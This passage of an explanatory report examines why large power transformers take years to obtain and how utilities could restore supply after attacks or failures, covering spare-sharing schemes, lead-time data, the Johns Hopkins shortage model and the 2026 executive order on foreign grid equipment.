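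Mismatches like this are one reason utilities order transformers designed for a particular place. A utility usually invites bids from manufacturers it has already approved, and the winner's engineers then work out the design and send drawings for approval. Patrick Tarver, a broker interviewed for POWER's *Transformers in 2026*, blames the shortage on this procurement process. He says approved-vendor lists and layers of internal rules keep utilities from buying from suppliers who could deliver sooner. A utility that orders an exact copy of an existing machine can skip most of the design work if the drawings still exist.

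### Waiting for a factory slot

A transformer factory has a limited number of winding machines, drying ovens and test bays, and a limited number of people who can use them. Each order waits its turn:

wait = orders ahead ÷ factory output + time to build

A hypothetical factory completes 20 transformers a year, needs six months to build each one and has 40 orders on its books. A new customer waits two years for a slot and two and a half years in all. If the factory gives an emergency order the next free slot, that order takes six months, and the other 40 each arrive about two and a half weeks later.

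Moving emergency orders to the front of the queue works less well when many customers have an emergency at once. If ten customers need new machines after a hurricane or an attack, the last of the ten waits about a year, and the 40 ordinary customers wait an extra six months. Some of the ordinary customers may be replacing worn-out transformers, so the delay adds to the risk of failures elsewhere.

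### Steel, copper and bought-in parts

The core of a transformer is a stack of thin steel sheets. The changing magnetic field that carries power between the coils also drives wasteful currents in the core, and the loss from these currents rises with the square of the sheets' thickness. The sheets are grain-oriented electrical steel, which mills roll and heat so that its crystals line up and carry the magnetic field easily along the sheet. Few mills can make this steel, and ordinary structural steel is a very poor substitute.

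Besides copper for its coils, a large transformer needs parts from specialist companies, such as bushings, the insulated connections that carry current through the wall of the steel tank. The fire at North Hyde most likely began in a bushing. *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* (Patel, 2026) reported in September that lead times for bushings had reached two years.

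Such a long wait for one part can cancel most of the benefit of jumping the queue. Suppose a utility would normally wait 98 weeks for a factory slot and 30 weeks for the work, or 128 in total. The factory orders the bushings on the first day, they take 104 weeks to arrive, and workers then need ten weeks to fit them and finish the transformer. Giving the utility the next free slot would cut the total only to 114 weeks, a saving of 14. If the factory also had suitable bushings in stock, the total would fall to 30 weeks, a saving of 98. Having the bushings in stock without the earlier slot would save nothing, because the utility would still have to wait its turn.

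### Winding, drying and testing

Workers do much of the assembly by hand, stacking the core sheet by sheet and winding insulated copper around cylinders. A misplaced turn or a damaged strip of insulation can cause a fault years later, and good winders take a long time to train. Extra shifts help only if the factory can find skilled workers for them.

The insulation around the copper is mostly paper and pressboard, which absorb water from the air. Water weakens insulation and makes it age faster, so the factory heats the whole assembly under vacuum, often for days, until almost no more water comes out. Drying is hard to speed up because water leaves thick insulation slowly. The factory then seals the assembly in its tank and fills the tank with oil, which insulates and cools the coils.

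Engineers then test the machine at voltages well above those of normal service and measure how much power it wastes. If the insulation fails, workers may have to take the transformer apart and rewind a coil, which can add months. To save time, a buyer can sometimes skip a test of the design, such as a long run to measure heating, if the factory has already tested an identical machine. Skipping the tests for faults in the individual machine is risky, because a failure in service could start a fire.

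### Moving and installing 400 tons

Before a long journey, workers drain the oil, remove the bushings and coolers, and fill the tank with dry gas to keep moisture out. Even then, the largest transformers are too heavy to fly, so they cross oceans by ship and continue on special rail wagons or multi-axle road trailers. Hauliers need permits, and engineers have to check that the bridges on the route can bear the load. In an emergency, officials can close roads and issue permits within hours, but strengthening a bridge takes longer.

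At the substation, crews refit the parts, draw a vacuum in the tank, fill it with oil, let the oil settle and repeat some of the tests. They also connect the relays that protect the machine. After a fire or an explosion, they may first have to clear the wreck and rebuild the foundation. Published lead times end at delivery, so a utility that depends on a new transformer waits somewhat longer than that.

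| Step | Can a buyer in an emergency shorten it? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Yes, by ordering a copy | Needs complete drawings and an identical site |
| Factory slot | Yes, by going ahead of other buyers | Other buyers wait longer |
| Steel, copper and parts | Only if somebody has stock | Scarce steel, slow supply of bushings |
| Core and winding | A little, with extra shifts | Few trained workers |
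| Drying | Hardly at all | Water leaves the insulation slowly |
| Testing | A little, for a copy of a tested design | A failed test can mean a rebuild |
| Transport | Yes, with quick permits | Weight, bridges and sea crossings |
| Installation | Yes, with crews working day and night | Oil filling, and clearing the old machine |

Most of a buyer's wait comes from the steps that an emergency can shorten most. Drying and testing take far less time than the queue, so a manufacturer could probably build a copy of an existing design in well under a year if the parts were in stock.

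### How long buyers have waited

Many of the widely quoted lead times come from the research company Wood Mackenzie. *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, by its analysts Chopra and Boucher, gave average lead times for 2021 and 2024. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) updated the average for power transformers to the second quarter of 2025, and POWER reported the same survey's figure for generator step-up transformers.

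Several other sources give figures for 2026. In S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026), the head of Hitachi Energy, the world's biggest transformer maker, gave an upper limit for the industry's waiting times. *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid* (Dunlop, 2026) cites the consultancy PwC. The trade publication Power Peak Digest summarises data from the research company Rystad Energy.

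| Period | Equipment | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Transformers, average | About 50 weeks | Chopra and Boucher |
| 2024 | Transformers, average | About 120 weeks | Chopra and Boucher |
| 2024 | Large transformers, range | 80 to 210 weeks | Chopra and Boucher |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Power transformers, average | 128 weeks | Wood Mackenzie |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Generator step-up transformers, average | 144 weeks | POWER |
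| January 2026 | Transformers, upper limit | 40 months (about 174 weeks) | S&P Global |
| 2026 | High-capacity transformers, upper limit | 4 years (about 208 weeks) | Dunlop |
| 2026 | Units of 100 MVA or more, Europe and North America | More than 24 months | Power Peak Digest |
| 2026 | Some large power transformers | 3 to 6 years | Power Peak Digest |

Lead times rose steeply until about 2024 and have since stayed high. They seem to keep growing in the table because the later rows are mostly upper limits and the earlier ones mostly averages. The average lead time for power transformers fell by ten weeks in the second quarter of 2025, and Rystad Energy found that growth in lead times had largely stopped over the past year. The four-year waits of 2026 are about as long as the longest waits of 2024.

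The 128-week average also combines modest substation units with some of the largest transformers on the grid, because Wood Mackenzie groups lead times by type of transformer, not by voltage. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* puts the wait at more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest. A utility may wait much longer than average to replace one of the largest units, and half as long for a smaller one.

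#### Ordinary orders and emergencies

The surveys describe commercial orders, in which buyers wait their turn and often plan years ahead. *America Makes The Wrong Steel For Its Transformer Supply Chain* (Alimento, 2026) reports that some utilities order five years in advance. Ordering this early protects their own projects but lengthens the queue for everyone behind them.

An emergency order may well arrive sooner. Tarver says he can deliver a standard substation transformer of any voltage class within 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the first drawings. He profits from such sales, and POWER says his claim is hard to verify because utilities face real constraints on what they buy. His estimate also leaves out design and approval time.

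After the North Hyde fire, National Grid planned to replace the burnt transformer by early 2026, within about a year and in less than half the average wait in the United States. The company may have had a suitable spare or a transformer already on order, in which case its plan is weak evidence of how quickly a factory can supply a new one.

Even Tarver's estimate would leave customers waiting more than a year if the utility had no spare and no other way to supply them.

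### Why the queue grew

Demand has risen much faster than factories can expand. According to POWER, US demand for generator step-up transformers grew by 274% between 2019 and 2025, and demand for substation power transformers by 116%. A 274% increase means that demand nearly quadrupled, although Fortune says it nearly tripled. Wood Mackenzie estimated that the country would have 30% fewer power transformers than it needed in 2025.

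Several kinds of buyer account for the rise. Each new power station needs a transformer to connect to the grid, and wind and solar projects add many smaller connections. Utilities are also replacing old units. Chopra and Boucher put the design life of a transformer at 35 to 40 years and describe a replacement programme that will last for decades. Data centres need transformers for their own supply, and utilities often need more transmission equipment to serve them.

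The AI industry makes break-ins easier, and those data centres also lengthen the queue for the equipment that a successful attack might destroy. Data-centre companies can pay more than most utilities. *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) quotes Yury Dvorkin of Johns Hopkins University as saying, "Transformers will first be delivered to whoever can pay the highest premium." A small electricity cooperative that lost a transformer could have to bid against one of the world's richest companies for a replacement.

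A long queue for new transformers is more dangerous when the ones in service are old. Dvorkin said in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) that growing demand wears out existing transformers sooner and that units past their service life fail more often. Each failure adds an order to the queue, and a longer queue keeps other worn-out units in service.

#### New factories

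Manufacturers have been cautious about building factories because a new one can take decades to break even, and a shortage may end before then. Chopra and Boucher add that companies which bought their technology and plant in the 1980s now have full order books and higher margins, so they have little reason to risk expanding.

That caution has weakened. POWER counted nearly $2 billion of commitments to North American transformer production since 2023. Siemens Energy planned to start making large power transformers in North Carolina in early 2027. Hitachi Energy is building a $457 million plant in Virginia, which should be the country's largest for these transformers by 2028. Rystad Energy expected factories worldwide to add nearly 200,000 MVA of annual capacity in 2026, with the United States adding the most.

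Some new factories will not help with the longest waits. *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers* (Walton, 2026) describes a Mississippi plant that will make units of 10 to 160 MVA for voltages up to 230 kilovolts. These could be enough for many substations, but not for the largest power stations or the highest-voltage lines. New plants also need the same steel, bushings and trained workers as existing ones. The expansions planned between 2026 and 2028 could still shorten the wait, which would make the same physical damage less harmful.

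### Imported machines and American steel

The United States depends on other countries for most of its large transformers. Chopra and Boucher estimated that domestic factories could meet only about 20% of U.S. demand for transformers. Alimento reports that imports and prices doubled from 2019 to 2025. NIAC called dependence on foreign transformers and electrical steel a significant national security risk.

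Relying on imported transformers also carries a political risk. Under the Defense Production Act, the US government can require companies to fill certain orders first, including orders to restore critical infrastructure. It has no such power over a factory in South Korea or Germany, and the government there might want the same production slot for a domestic utility. If an attack or a storm damaged grids in several countries, buyers who depend on imports might have to wait behind the manufacturers' home customers.

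American factories depend on scarce materials too. Fortune reports that a single US mill makes the special steel for transformer cores, but Kaptur (2023), a member of Congress, said in a letter to the energy secretary that the only domestic producer of electrical steel, Cleveland-Cliffs, worked at two plants. On either account, a fire, strike or breakdown at one company could delay transformer production across the country and force factories to look abroad for steel.

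Alimento argues that the country also makes the wrong kind of electrical steel for a modern grid. If that is right, producing more of the existing grades domestically would solve only part of the problem.

Trade policy can shift dependence on imports from one product to another without ending it. According to EEPower's *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows*, monthly US imports of transformer cores rose from $10 million in 2018, when an earlier round of tariffs began, to more than $40 million in 2025. Higher prices account for some of the increase, but American factories also appear to be buying finished cores abroad instead of cutting and stacking their own. POWER reports that tariffs of up to 50% on copper and wider duties on steel now raise costs for domestic factories as well as for importers.

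### The Johns Hopkins model

Lead times measure the current wait for equipment. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, *Cell Reports Sustainability*, November 2026) estimates how far equipment supply could fall behind by 2030. It covers transformers and other equipment that connects electricity supply to demand, such as solar inverters and electric-car chargers.

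Their model begins with the capacity that the United States will need to install each year:

required capacity = new capacity for growth + replacements for old equipment

For the growth term, the researchers used records of power stations and projections of new ones. They assumed that each gigawatt of generation needs 1.1 gigavolt-amperes (GVA, or thousand MVA) of generator step-up transformers, 2.25 of transmission transformers and 2.32 of distribution transformers, for a total of 5.67.

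The replacement estimate uses a curve for each type of equipment, showing the share that survives to a given age. On the optimistic curve, half of all transformers are still in service at about 46 years, and on the pessimistic curve, at about 39. On the optimistic curve, about 3.4% of the transformer capacity installed in 1985 needs replacing in 2030.

Yao and Dvorkin then converted capacity into material requirements. A GVA of conventional transformers contains about 1,030 tons of steel and 66 tons of copper. Using international trade and production data, they estimated how much of each material would reach makers of grid equipment. When there was not enough of a material for all equipment, the model divided it proportionally among the types as far as possible, then gave transformers priority.

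Copper runs short first, from 2027, and steel and nickel approach their limits by 2030. With high growth in electricity demand, the country would need about 739 GVA of transformers in 2030 and would get 632, a shortfall of 14.5%. Data centres could cause up to two thirds of the shortage across all the equipment, according to Tuddenham. In a scenario where a trade disruption cuts material from less predictable partner countries by 70%, the transformer shortfall grows to 25%.

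| Scenario for 2030 | Transformer shortfall |
|---|---|
| Moderate growth | None |
| High growth | 14.5% |
| High growth with shorter equipment lifetimes | 12.6% |
| High growth with a trade disruption | 25.0% |
| High growth, with existing transformers used more fully | 5.0% |

Shorter lifetimes reduce the shortfall because they move more replacements to the years before 2025. The last row assumes that utilities adjust each transformer's permitted load to its actual condition and so need 10% fewer new ones. This is one of the quicker ways to shorten the queue because it uses no factory capacity.

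A percentage shortfall converts only roughly into a lead time. If every unmet order waited, makers would need about 9 more weeks at the same rate of output to clear the 2030 shortfall in the high-growth case, and about 17 weeks in the case with a trade disruption. These are small additions to a wait that already exceeds two years, but they would accumulate if similar shortfalls recurred each year.

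Yao and Dvorkin present their results as scenarios, and the real wait for a large transformer could be longer. Their model covers materials but not factory slots, skilled labour or special parts, so it could show enough copper for a transformer that no factory has room to build. It also appears to treat steel as a single material, 79% of it American by 2030. If so, it misses the dependence on one domestic maker of electrical steel. But the wait could be shorter if higher prices lead buyers to postpone projects or manufacturers to find substitutes, which the model doesn't include.

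The transformer figures combine all three types, including the small distribution transformers on neighbourhood poles. Distribution transformers make up about 41% of the capacity the model assumes for each new gigawatt of generation. A utility therefore cannot use the 14.5% figure to judge how hard it would be to replace one particular high-voltage machine.

Dvorkin's own forecast is more pessimistic than his moderate scenario. He told Trapnell that the country would probably have transformer shortages by 2030 even without the most aggressive growth in demand. Both can be true if demand falls between the scenarios, or if factories reach full capacity before they run out of copper.

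### The order on foreign equipment

On 26 August 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), that treats some foreign equipment as a security risk. It warns of "digital backdoors" through which another country could reach grid equipment remotely. It also cites the risk that a trade dispute could cut the US off from equipment it needs. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the order significantly expands one from 2020, which had already led to a ban by the Energy Department.

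The order covers only some foreign transformers, despite its sweeping language. It lets the energy secretary block new purchases, imports and installations of foreign-made equipment for the high-voltage grid if two conditions hold. First, the equipment, or a related critical component or service, must come from a company under the control or jurisdiction of a "Covered Foreign Entity", a term that includes countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, and others that the secretary may add. Second, the deal must pose an undue risk of sabotage or supply disruption, or another unacceptable risk to national security. A transformer from an allied country with no such connection would not meet these conditions.

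The secretary can also exempt equipment and suppliers in advance, or approve a purchase on condition that the buyer reduces the risk. The secretary may require owners to monitor, isolate, disconnect or replace equipment already in use, after considering reliability and whether secure replacements are available. The Energy Department has until 24 December 2026 to publish the rules it needs to carry out the order.

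#### Less digital risk, fewer suppliers

The order could reduce digital risk most in equipment that depends on software. Its list includes relays, industrial controllers and large inverters as well as transformers. If a manufacturer had hidden remote access in such a device, an attacker who knew of it could get in and gain control with much less work. Known attackers have used other routes, though, and investigators have not reported that any of the attacks on power systems in Ukraine, Poland or Britain relied on a manufacturer's built-in backdoor.

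A transformer's core and coils contain no software, but the electronics that monitor the machine and control its cooling and voltage can. Banning a transformer to reduce digital risk therefore removes the entire machine from supply because of a small part of it.

That cost could be large. Kizhakedath (2026), in *US Ban on Chinese Power Equipment Threatens $22 Billion Import Market*, warns that the order could disrupt imports that have totaled more than $22 billion since 2025. The disruption could be much smaller, depending on how many suppliers the secretary blocks. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Trump Foreign Equipment Order Perplexes Power Cos* expect compliance to make projects slower and more expensive. If the secretary required utilities to replace installed transformers, those orders would join the same queue as repairs after a storm or an attack.

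Uncertainty alone may slow orders until the rules are published. Manufacturers have asked for clearer rules on software and digital products, whose country of origin can be hard to establish (Walton, 2026, *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid*). A utility that can't tell whether a transformer's monitoring system will be allowed may delay the whole purchase.

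The risk formula can be used to compare the two effects. Suppose the order cuts the yearly chance of a destructive attack by a fifth, from 1% to 0.8%, but a thinner market makes customers who depend on new equipment wait a quarter longer. If those customers account for nearly all the harm, the effects cancel out, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Customers would also wait longer after any fire or storm that destroys a transformer.

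The secretary's power to attach conditions could reduce that trade-off. A utility might be allowed to import a transformer if it fitted monitoring and control devices from an approved supplier. It would keep access to the machine with the longest lead time and replace only the parts that run software.

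## Restoring supply before new equipment arrives

A utility that loses a large transformer can often reconnect its customers long before a factory delivers a new one. It can send power by another route, load its surviving transformers more heavily, ration supply, bring in generators, install a spare or repair the damaged one. Duke Energy reconnected its customers in Moore County in four days, and the Utah cooperative did so in one. How well these methods work depends on what the utility has prepared and how much equipment it loses at once.

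### Using what still works

Rerouting power is usually the quickest way to restore supply because operators can do it by switching. GAO's *DOE Could Better Support Industry Efforts to Ensure Adequate Transformer Reserves* (2023), an audit for the US Congress, found that some utilities had arranged their networks so that power could flow around a substation during repairs. Some also kept "hot" spares, which stay connected even though the network can run without them. A hot spare can take over at once, as the standby transformer at North Hyde did, but a fire at the substation can put it out of action too. Utilities can also take a transformer from a less important substation.

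Operators can also temporarily run the surviving transformers above their ratings. A rating is mainly a limit on heat, which ages the paper insulation. A common engineering rule is that insulation ages about twice as fast for every 6°C rise in temperature. The oil takes hours to warm up, so a transformer in good condition can often carry more than its rated load through an evening peak.

In the earlier example of a substation with three 100-megawatt transformers, losing two left it 30 megawatts short during the six-hour peak. Running the third at 130% for those hours would cover the shortfall. If its insulation ran 12°C hotter than its rating allows, it would age by a full day in six hours. Over a few months, this would use up only a modest part of the transformer's life, but the extra heat could make an already worn transformer fail.

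If a shortage remains, the utility has to ration. Rolling blackouts cut power to whole districts in turn, but a utility would often prefer to keep only the most important buildings supplied. The National Research Council noted in 2012 that many local circuits served police stations and filling stations along with less critical customers. Remotely operated switches could separate them, but on many networks crews would have had to disconnect the less critical buildings one by one.

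Mobile generators can supply those buildings instead. The council advised utilities to agree with local officials, before any outage, on who should get generators first. Supplying a whole district is much harder. A two-megawatt generator on a trailer might run a hospital, but a town drawing 50 megawatts would need 25 of them and roughly 300,000 litres of diesel a day.

Solar panels, batteries and small local generators could supply groups of customers cut off from the main grid. The National Academies found in 2017 that utilities would first have to upgrade their networks and be able to monitor and control this equipment, much of which they don't own.

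### Moving a spare or repairing the old machine

A utility that has a spare transformer in a warehouse still has to move it to the substation. One utility told GAO that moving a large transformer about 275 miles by road had cost more than $400,000, and another had paid over $1 million for a suitable trailer. The heaviest units travel on special rail wagons called Schnabel cars, of which the US electrical industry had ten in April 2023. If several utilities needed to move transformers in the same week, they might have to wait for vehicles as well as for the transformers themselves.

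A mobile substation, which carries a transformer and its switchgear on trailers, avoids much of that work. It suits small networks like the one in Utah better than major substations, because its transformer may differ greatly from the one it replaces.

Repair is sometimes quicker than replacement, as PG&E found at Metcalf. Damage to a bushing or a cooler can disable a transformer whose core and coils are undamaged, and a utility with the part in stock can fix it without the two-year wait for bushings. Some utilities told GAO that they kept spare bushings and relied more heavily on refurbishing old transformers. A transformer with burnt coils usually needs a workshop and skilled winders, so repairing it may take months.

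After an attack, the police may also want to keep repair crews away from the damage while officers collect evidence. The National Academies recommended formal agreements to give crews prompt access, and warned that investigators might treat hacked computers as evidence too. Restoring supply quickly can also hinder an investigation, as when the restart of the second Polish plant erased records that investigators needed.

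### A transformer that travels by truck

The US Department of Homeland Security tried to shorten transport and installation with its Recovery Transformer project, known as RecX. The project grew out of a 2006 proposal by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, for a smaller, lighter emergency transformer. To save weight, the institute's design would run at about 155°C instead of 110°C and be less efficient, at about 99.0% compared with 99.8% for an ordinary unit, according to the National Research Council. At a load of 200 megawatts, it would lose 2 megawatts as heat instead of 0.4.

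The manufacturer ABB built three transformers for RecX, one for each of the three alternating currents, called phases, that carry grid power. A single large transformer often handles all three phases, but using separate ones made each unit light enough to go by truck instead of train or barge. The same convoy carried the oil, coolers and bushings, and the team had obtained road permits in advance.

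The convoy drove from St Louis to a substation near Houston, where crews installed the units and put them into service. The move and installation took less than a week, according to the National Academies, which date the move to March 2013. But a workshop discussed the move in February 2013, so it probably took place in 2012. The same steps usually take two to three months, according to the workshop summary, also from the National Academies.

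In tests, the units were about as reliable and efficient as ordinary ones, so a utility could use them permanently. They cost $7.5 million, and that type normally costs $6 million to $10 million. But the project produced only enough to replace one transformer, and the department's funding ended before anyone developed versions for the highest voltages.

The one-week figure comes from a single planned demonstration that started with transformers already built. In an emergency, crews might face blocked roads or have to remove a burnt transformer first. RecX removed most of the delay in moving and installing a spare, but someone still has to order and pay for the spare years earlier. In 2017 the National Academies were still urging the government and industry to make and stockpile such transformers more aggressively.

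### The industry's sharing schemes

US utilities run several schemes for sharing spares. GAO described four of them in 2023:

| Scheme | How it works | When it applies | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare Transformer Equipment Program (STEP) | Members must keep a set number of spares and sell them to one another when required | An act of terrorism, with a presidential declaration of emergency or a grid security emergency | 57 owners of transmission equipment, March 2023 |
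| SpareConnect | An online network puts owners in touch, and they agree their own terms | Emergencies and other unusual failures | 120 owners, March 2023 |
| RESTORE | Members commit to sell one another transformers and other equipment | A catastrophe or physical attack that cuts off customers or threatens the grid's stability | 18 companies with 40 utilities, October 2022 |
| Grid Assurance | Subscribers pay a company to store equipment and plan its delivery | Events that subscribers declare, including cyberattacks and severe weather | 31 companies in parts of 28 states, March 2023 |

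STEP has the strictest contract. According to the National Research Council, each member's quota of spares depends on how much transformer capacity it would need after losing its most important substations. Another member can then buy a committed spare at a set price. Federal regulators approved such transfers in advance so that utilities would not need permission during an emergency. The regulators also judged the scheme prudent, which helps members recover its costs through customers' bills.

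However, an accidental fire like the one at North Hyde would not trigger STEP members' obligation to sell spares, although they could choose to. A member that sells a spare must replace it within 18 months, or about 78 weeks. In mid-2025 the average lead time for a power transformer was 128 weeks, so a utility could struggle to meet that deadline unless it already had a replacement on order.

More is known about the schemes' membership than about how many transformers they hold. None of the counts in the table gives the number of transformers available, and adding the counts up would overstate the schemes' reach because a company can join more than one. The member counts are also hard to compare. Unger, in *For grid resiliency, Midwest utility joins others in sharing critical transmission equipment*, counted 28 companies in RESTORE in 2017, while GAO's later figure was 18 companies or 40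 utilities, depending on what one counts. STEP had 56 members in 2016 and 57 by 2023.

Small utilities benefit least from these arrangements. None of the cooperatives or city-owned utilities that GAO interviewed belonged to a sharing scheme. Some worried about the cost and paperwork, and others had never heard of the schemes. They relied on agreements with neighbouring utilities, which mostly covered sending repair crews. Cooperatives and public utilities were still largely left out in April 2026, according to *The Next Project Vault Should Protect America's Power Grid* (Giamo, 2026).

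Grid operators also appear not to know how well the spares would cover them. In the spring of 2026, PJM, which runs the high-voltage grid across all or part of 13 eastern states, asked its transmission owners whether they had a plan for equipment that takes a year or more to replace (*TPL-001-5 Spare Equipment Strategy Data Request*, 2026). Owners without a plan had to list that equipment. Outsiders are unlikely to see the answers because such a list would reveal weak points.

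### When the spares run out

Suppose a group of utilities shares five spare transformers, all interchangeable with the ones in service. Each transformer the group loses cuts off 20,000 customers who have no other source of power. A spare takes three weeks to move and install, while a new unit takes a year even as an emergency order.

| Transformers lost | Replaced by a spare after 3 weeks | Replaced by the factory after a year | Customer-hours lost |
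|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 40 million |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 50 million |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 225 million |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 575 million |

If the group loses four transformers, every customer has power again in three weeks, but if it loses eight, three districts wait a year and the total harm is 14 times as great. Each of the first five losses adds about 10 million customer-hours without power, and the sixth adds 175 million.

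Moving spares faster would help most when there are enough to replace every lost transformer. If crews could install each spare in one week, as they did with RecX, the harm from four losses would fall by two thirds, to about 13 million customer-hours. The harm from eight losses would fall by only 6%, because most of it comes from the three districts without a spare. A sixth spare would reduce that harm far more, but would not help after four losses.

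Temporary measures reduce the increase in harm from four losses to eight. If rerouting and rationing cut outages in the three waiting districts to four hours a day, eight losses would cause about 138 million customer-hours of outages, still more than three times the total from four losses.

The factory's lead time has no effect on customers who get a spare, but it accounts for nearly all the harm once the spares are gone. The threshold falls as spares are used. After losing four transformers, the group has one spare until the factory refills the pool. If a second event destroyed just two transformers in the meantime, a district would have to wait for a new one, so more frequent attacks could make each one more severe.

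#### Why a spare may not fit

The example assumes that any spare can replace any transformer. Real pools contain different types, and each type has its own threshold. Suppose three of the five spares suit 345-kilovolt substations and the other two suit 230-kilovolt ones. If the group loses four 230-kilovolt units, two districts must wait for new units from the factory while three spares go unused. The harm rises from 40 million customer-hours to about 370 million.

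Pereira (2026), in slides for the US Department of Energy, gives an average production run of about 1.3 large transformers per design. At that rate, 100 transformers would come in about 77 designs, and most would be the only one of their design. A replacement need not be identical, but a poor match may work only at reduced load, as with the mismatched pair in the previous section.

Standard transformer designs would make each spare useful in more places. Utility officials told GAO that standardising would be very expensive and could mean rebuilding parts of the grid. One utility took about 15 years to settle a long-term purchase contract because its staff struggled to agree on specifications. It ended up with fewer types of transformer and fewer kinds of spare part to store.

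### Whether the government should own a reserve

Pooling spares saves money because few utilities will need one at the same time. If 100 utilities each have a 1% chance of needing an emergency transformer over ten years, each has little reason to spend up to $10 million on one. Yet the chance that at least one utility will need a spare is about 63%. The National Research Council used similar reasoning to argue that the public should share the cost of preparing for terrorist attacks, since the risk to any one utility is modest even if the national risk is substantial.

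In 2015, Congress asked the Department of Energy to plan a strategic transformer reserve. In its 2017 report, the department advised against federal ownership and favoured the industry's own schemes, Unger reports. Congress asked in 2021 for a further assessment, due in May 2022, which the department had not finished by July 2023. GAO then urged the department to plan support for utilities, especially small ones, and the department partly agreed.

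Most of the people GAO interviewed thought a federal transformer reserve would be hard to run. It would need many types, stored within reach of utilities across the country, and officials would have to decide which utility got a transformer when several needed it. Buying for the reserve would also lengthen the queue for new transformers. The National Academies cautioned that utilities might buy fewer spares if they expected the government to supply them, and recommended limiting any federally funded stock to major disasters.

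Small utilities suggested to GAO that the government could stock mobile substations. These would restore some supply while a utility waited for a permanent replacement, and a few types might serve many small networks.

Later proposals have tried to avoid adding to the queue of orders. In 2024 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council suggested a "virtual reserve", according to the trade publication Utility Dive. The government would make purchases to steady demand for manufacturers and would sell transformers during shortages. That could encourage manufacturers to expand, but starting the purchases during the present shortage would make the shortage worse at first.

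Giamo proposes an independent company to stock spare equipment, with a loan from the US Export-Import Bank. The model is a $12 billion reserve of critical minerals that the government announced in February 2026. Utilities, data centres and manufacturers would pay for access. The company could also stock parts and materials for factories, so that they could fill emergency orders faster when they were short of bushings or steel. Members could take equipment for routine use if they replaced it, which would keep the stock from becoming obsolete. But replacements take two years or more, so the reserve might be half empty when an attack or a storm came.

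The Department of Energy has planned a programme of up to $375 million to strengthen domestic production of transformers and their parts. At the highest price that utilities gave GAO, the same sum would buy about 37 large transformers. More factory capacity would shorten the wait for every buyer, but that would take years, whereas a spare is useful as soon as it reaches the warehouse.

### Restarting a whole grid

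Spare transformers do not help when the whole grid has lost power but its transformers are intact. Most power stations need electricity to run their own pumps, fans and controls, so they cannot restart on their own after a complete blackout. Unless a neighbouring grid can supply that electricity, operators must restart the grid without outside power, which is called a black start.

In the sequence the National Academies describe, generators that can start without power from the grid, such as some hydropower plants, first supply nuclear plants so that staff can shut them down safely. The generators then supply other power stations and the pumping stations that keep gas flowing to those power stations. As more generators start, operators reconnect customers. Operators may expand several separate islands of supply before synchronizing and connecting them.

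Reconnecting customers can destabilize a small island. Reconnecting a town that draws 20 megawatts raises demand by less than 0.1% on a 25,000-megawatt grid, but by 10% on an island producing 200 megawatts. An increase that large can lower the frequency far enough for generators to disconnect and black out the island again. Operators therefore have to reconnect customers in small blocks and let the generators settle after each one.

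#### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power in a cascading blackout that was not caused by an attack. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the collapse took less than 90 seconds and affected more than 50 million people. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, attributes it to a combination of oscillations, poor voltage control and generators disconnecting. The voltage rose quickly and more generators disconnected.

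The Spanish operator restored power to the first substation ten minutes after the collapse, using electricity from France, according to Red Eléctrica (2025). Hydropower plants and the link to Morocco also helped, according to ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain*. By 3:30 p.m., operators had eight black-start islands running in Spain. Some of the first attempts to restore power failed, and some lines disconnected repeatedly, Power Peak Digest reports. The Portuguese transmission grid was fully restored at 12:22 a.m. and the Spanish one at 4 a.m. By 7 a.m., 18.5 hours after the collapse, Spain was meeting 99.95% of its demand.

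Operators could work that fast because the equipment was intact. They did not have to wait for a transformer, so recovery took only as long as restarting power stations and reconnecting the network in the right order.

The outage was reversible but enormous. If 20 million customers waited eight hours on average, they lost 160 million customer-hours, more than 35 times the highest estimate for Moore County, where customers waited for replacement equipment. In the hypothetical spare pool, a group that lost five transformers would lose less than a third as many customer-hours as this outage. This comparison contradicts the strong claim that replacement time decides severity, because a day without power across two countries adds up to more lost customer-hours than weeks without it in a few districts.

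Recovery might be harder after an attack. Spain and Portugal could draw power from neighbouring grids, and their operators could trust their control systems. The National Research Council warned that problems could recur if malicious software remained in a grid's control systems. If the grid blacked out again each time operators restored it, it could stay down for much longer than a day, even with no broken equipment.

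Operators also get little practice at black starts, because they cannot rehearse a full one without shutting down the grid. They rely instead on drills and on tests of individual power stations. After the Iberian blackout, the expert panel called for mandatory black-start tests every three years, and after significant changes to voltage control or protection equipment, according to Digital Substation. Such tests would reveal start-up failures before an emergency.

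## Engineering that takes dangerous functions out of digital reach

Spare transformers and black-start drills shorten the recovery from an attack. Engineers can also limit the damage by building power systems in which no digital command can break the most important machines. Idaho National Laboratory, which ran the Aurora generator test, has developed two approaches to this. Cyber-informed engineering (CIE) is a set of principles for designing physical systems so that a digital failure or attack cannot cause the worst outcomes. Consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE) is a step-by-step method for identifying an operator's worst possible outcomes and removing the digital means of causing them.

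### Assuming that the attacker gets in

Oberhaus (2025), in *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*, explains that CCE's developers expect a skilled and determined hacker to get into any network they target. Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020), in *CCE Phase 1*, tell an operator's team to assume that the attacker also has every password and physical access to the site, understands the equipment, and can pay for whatever tools and engineers the attack needs.

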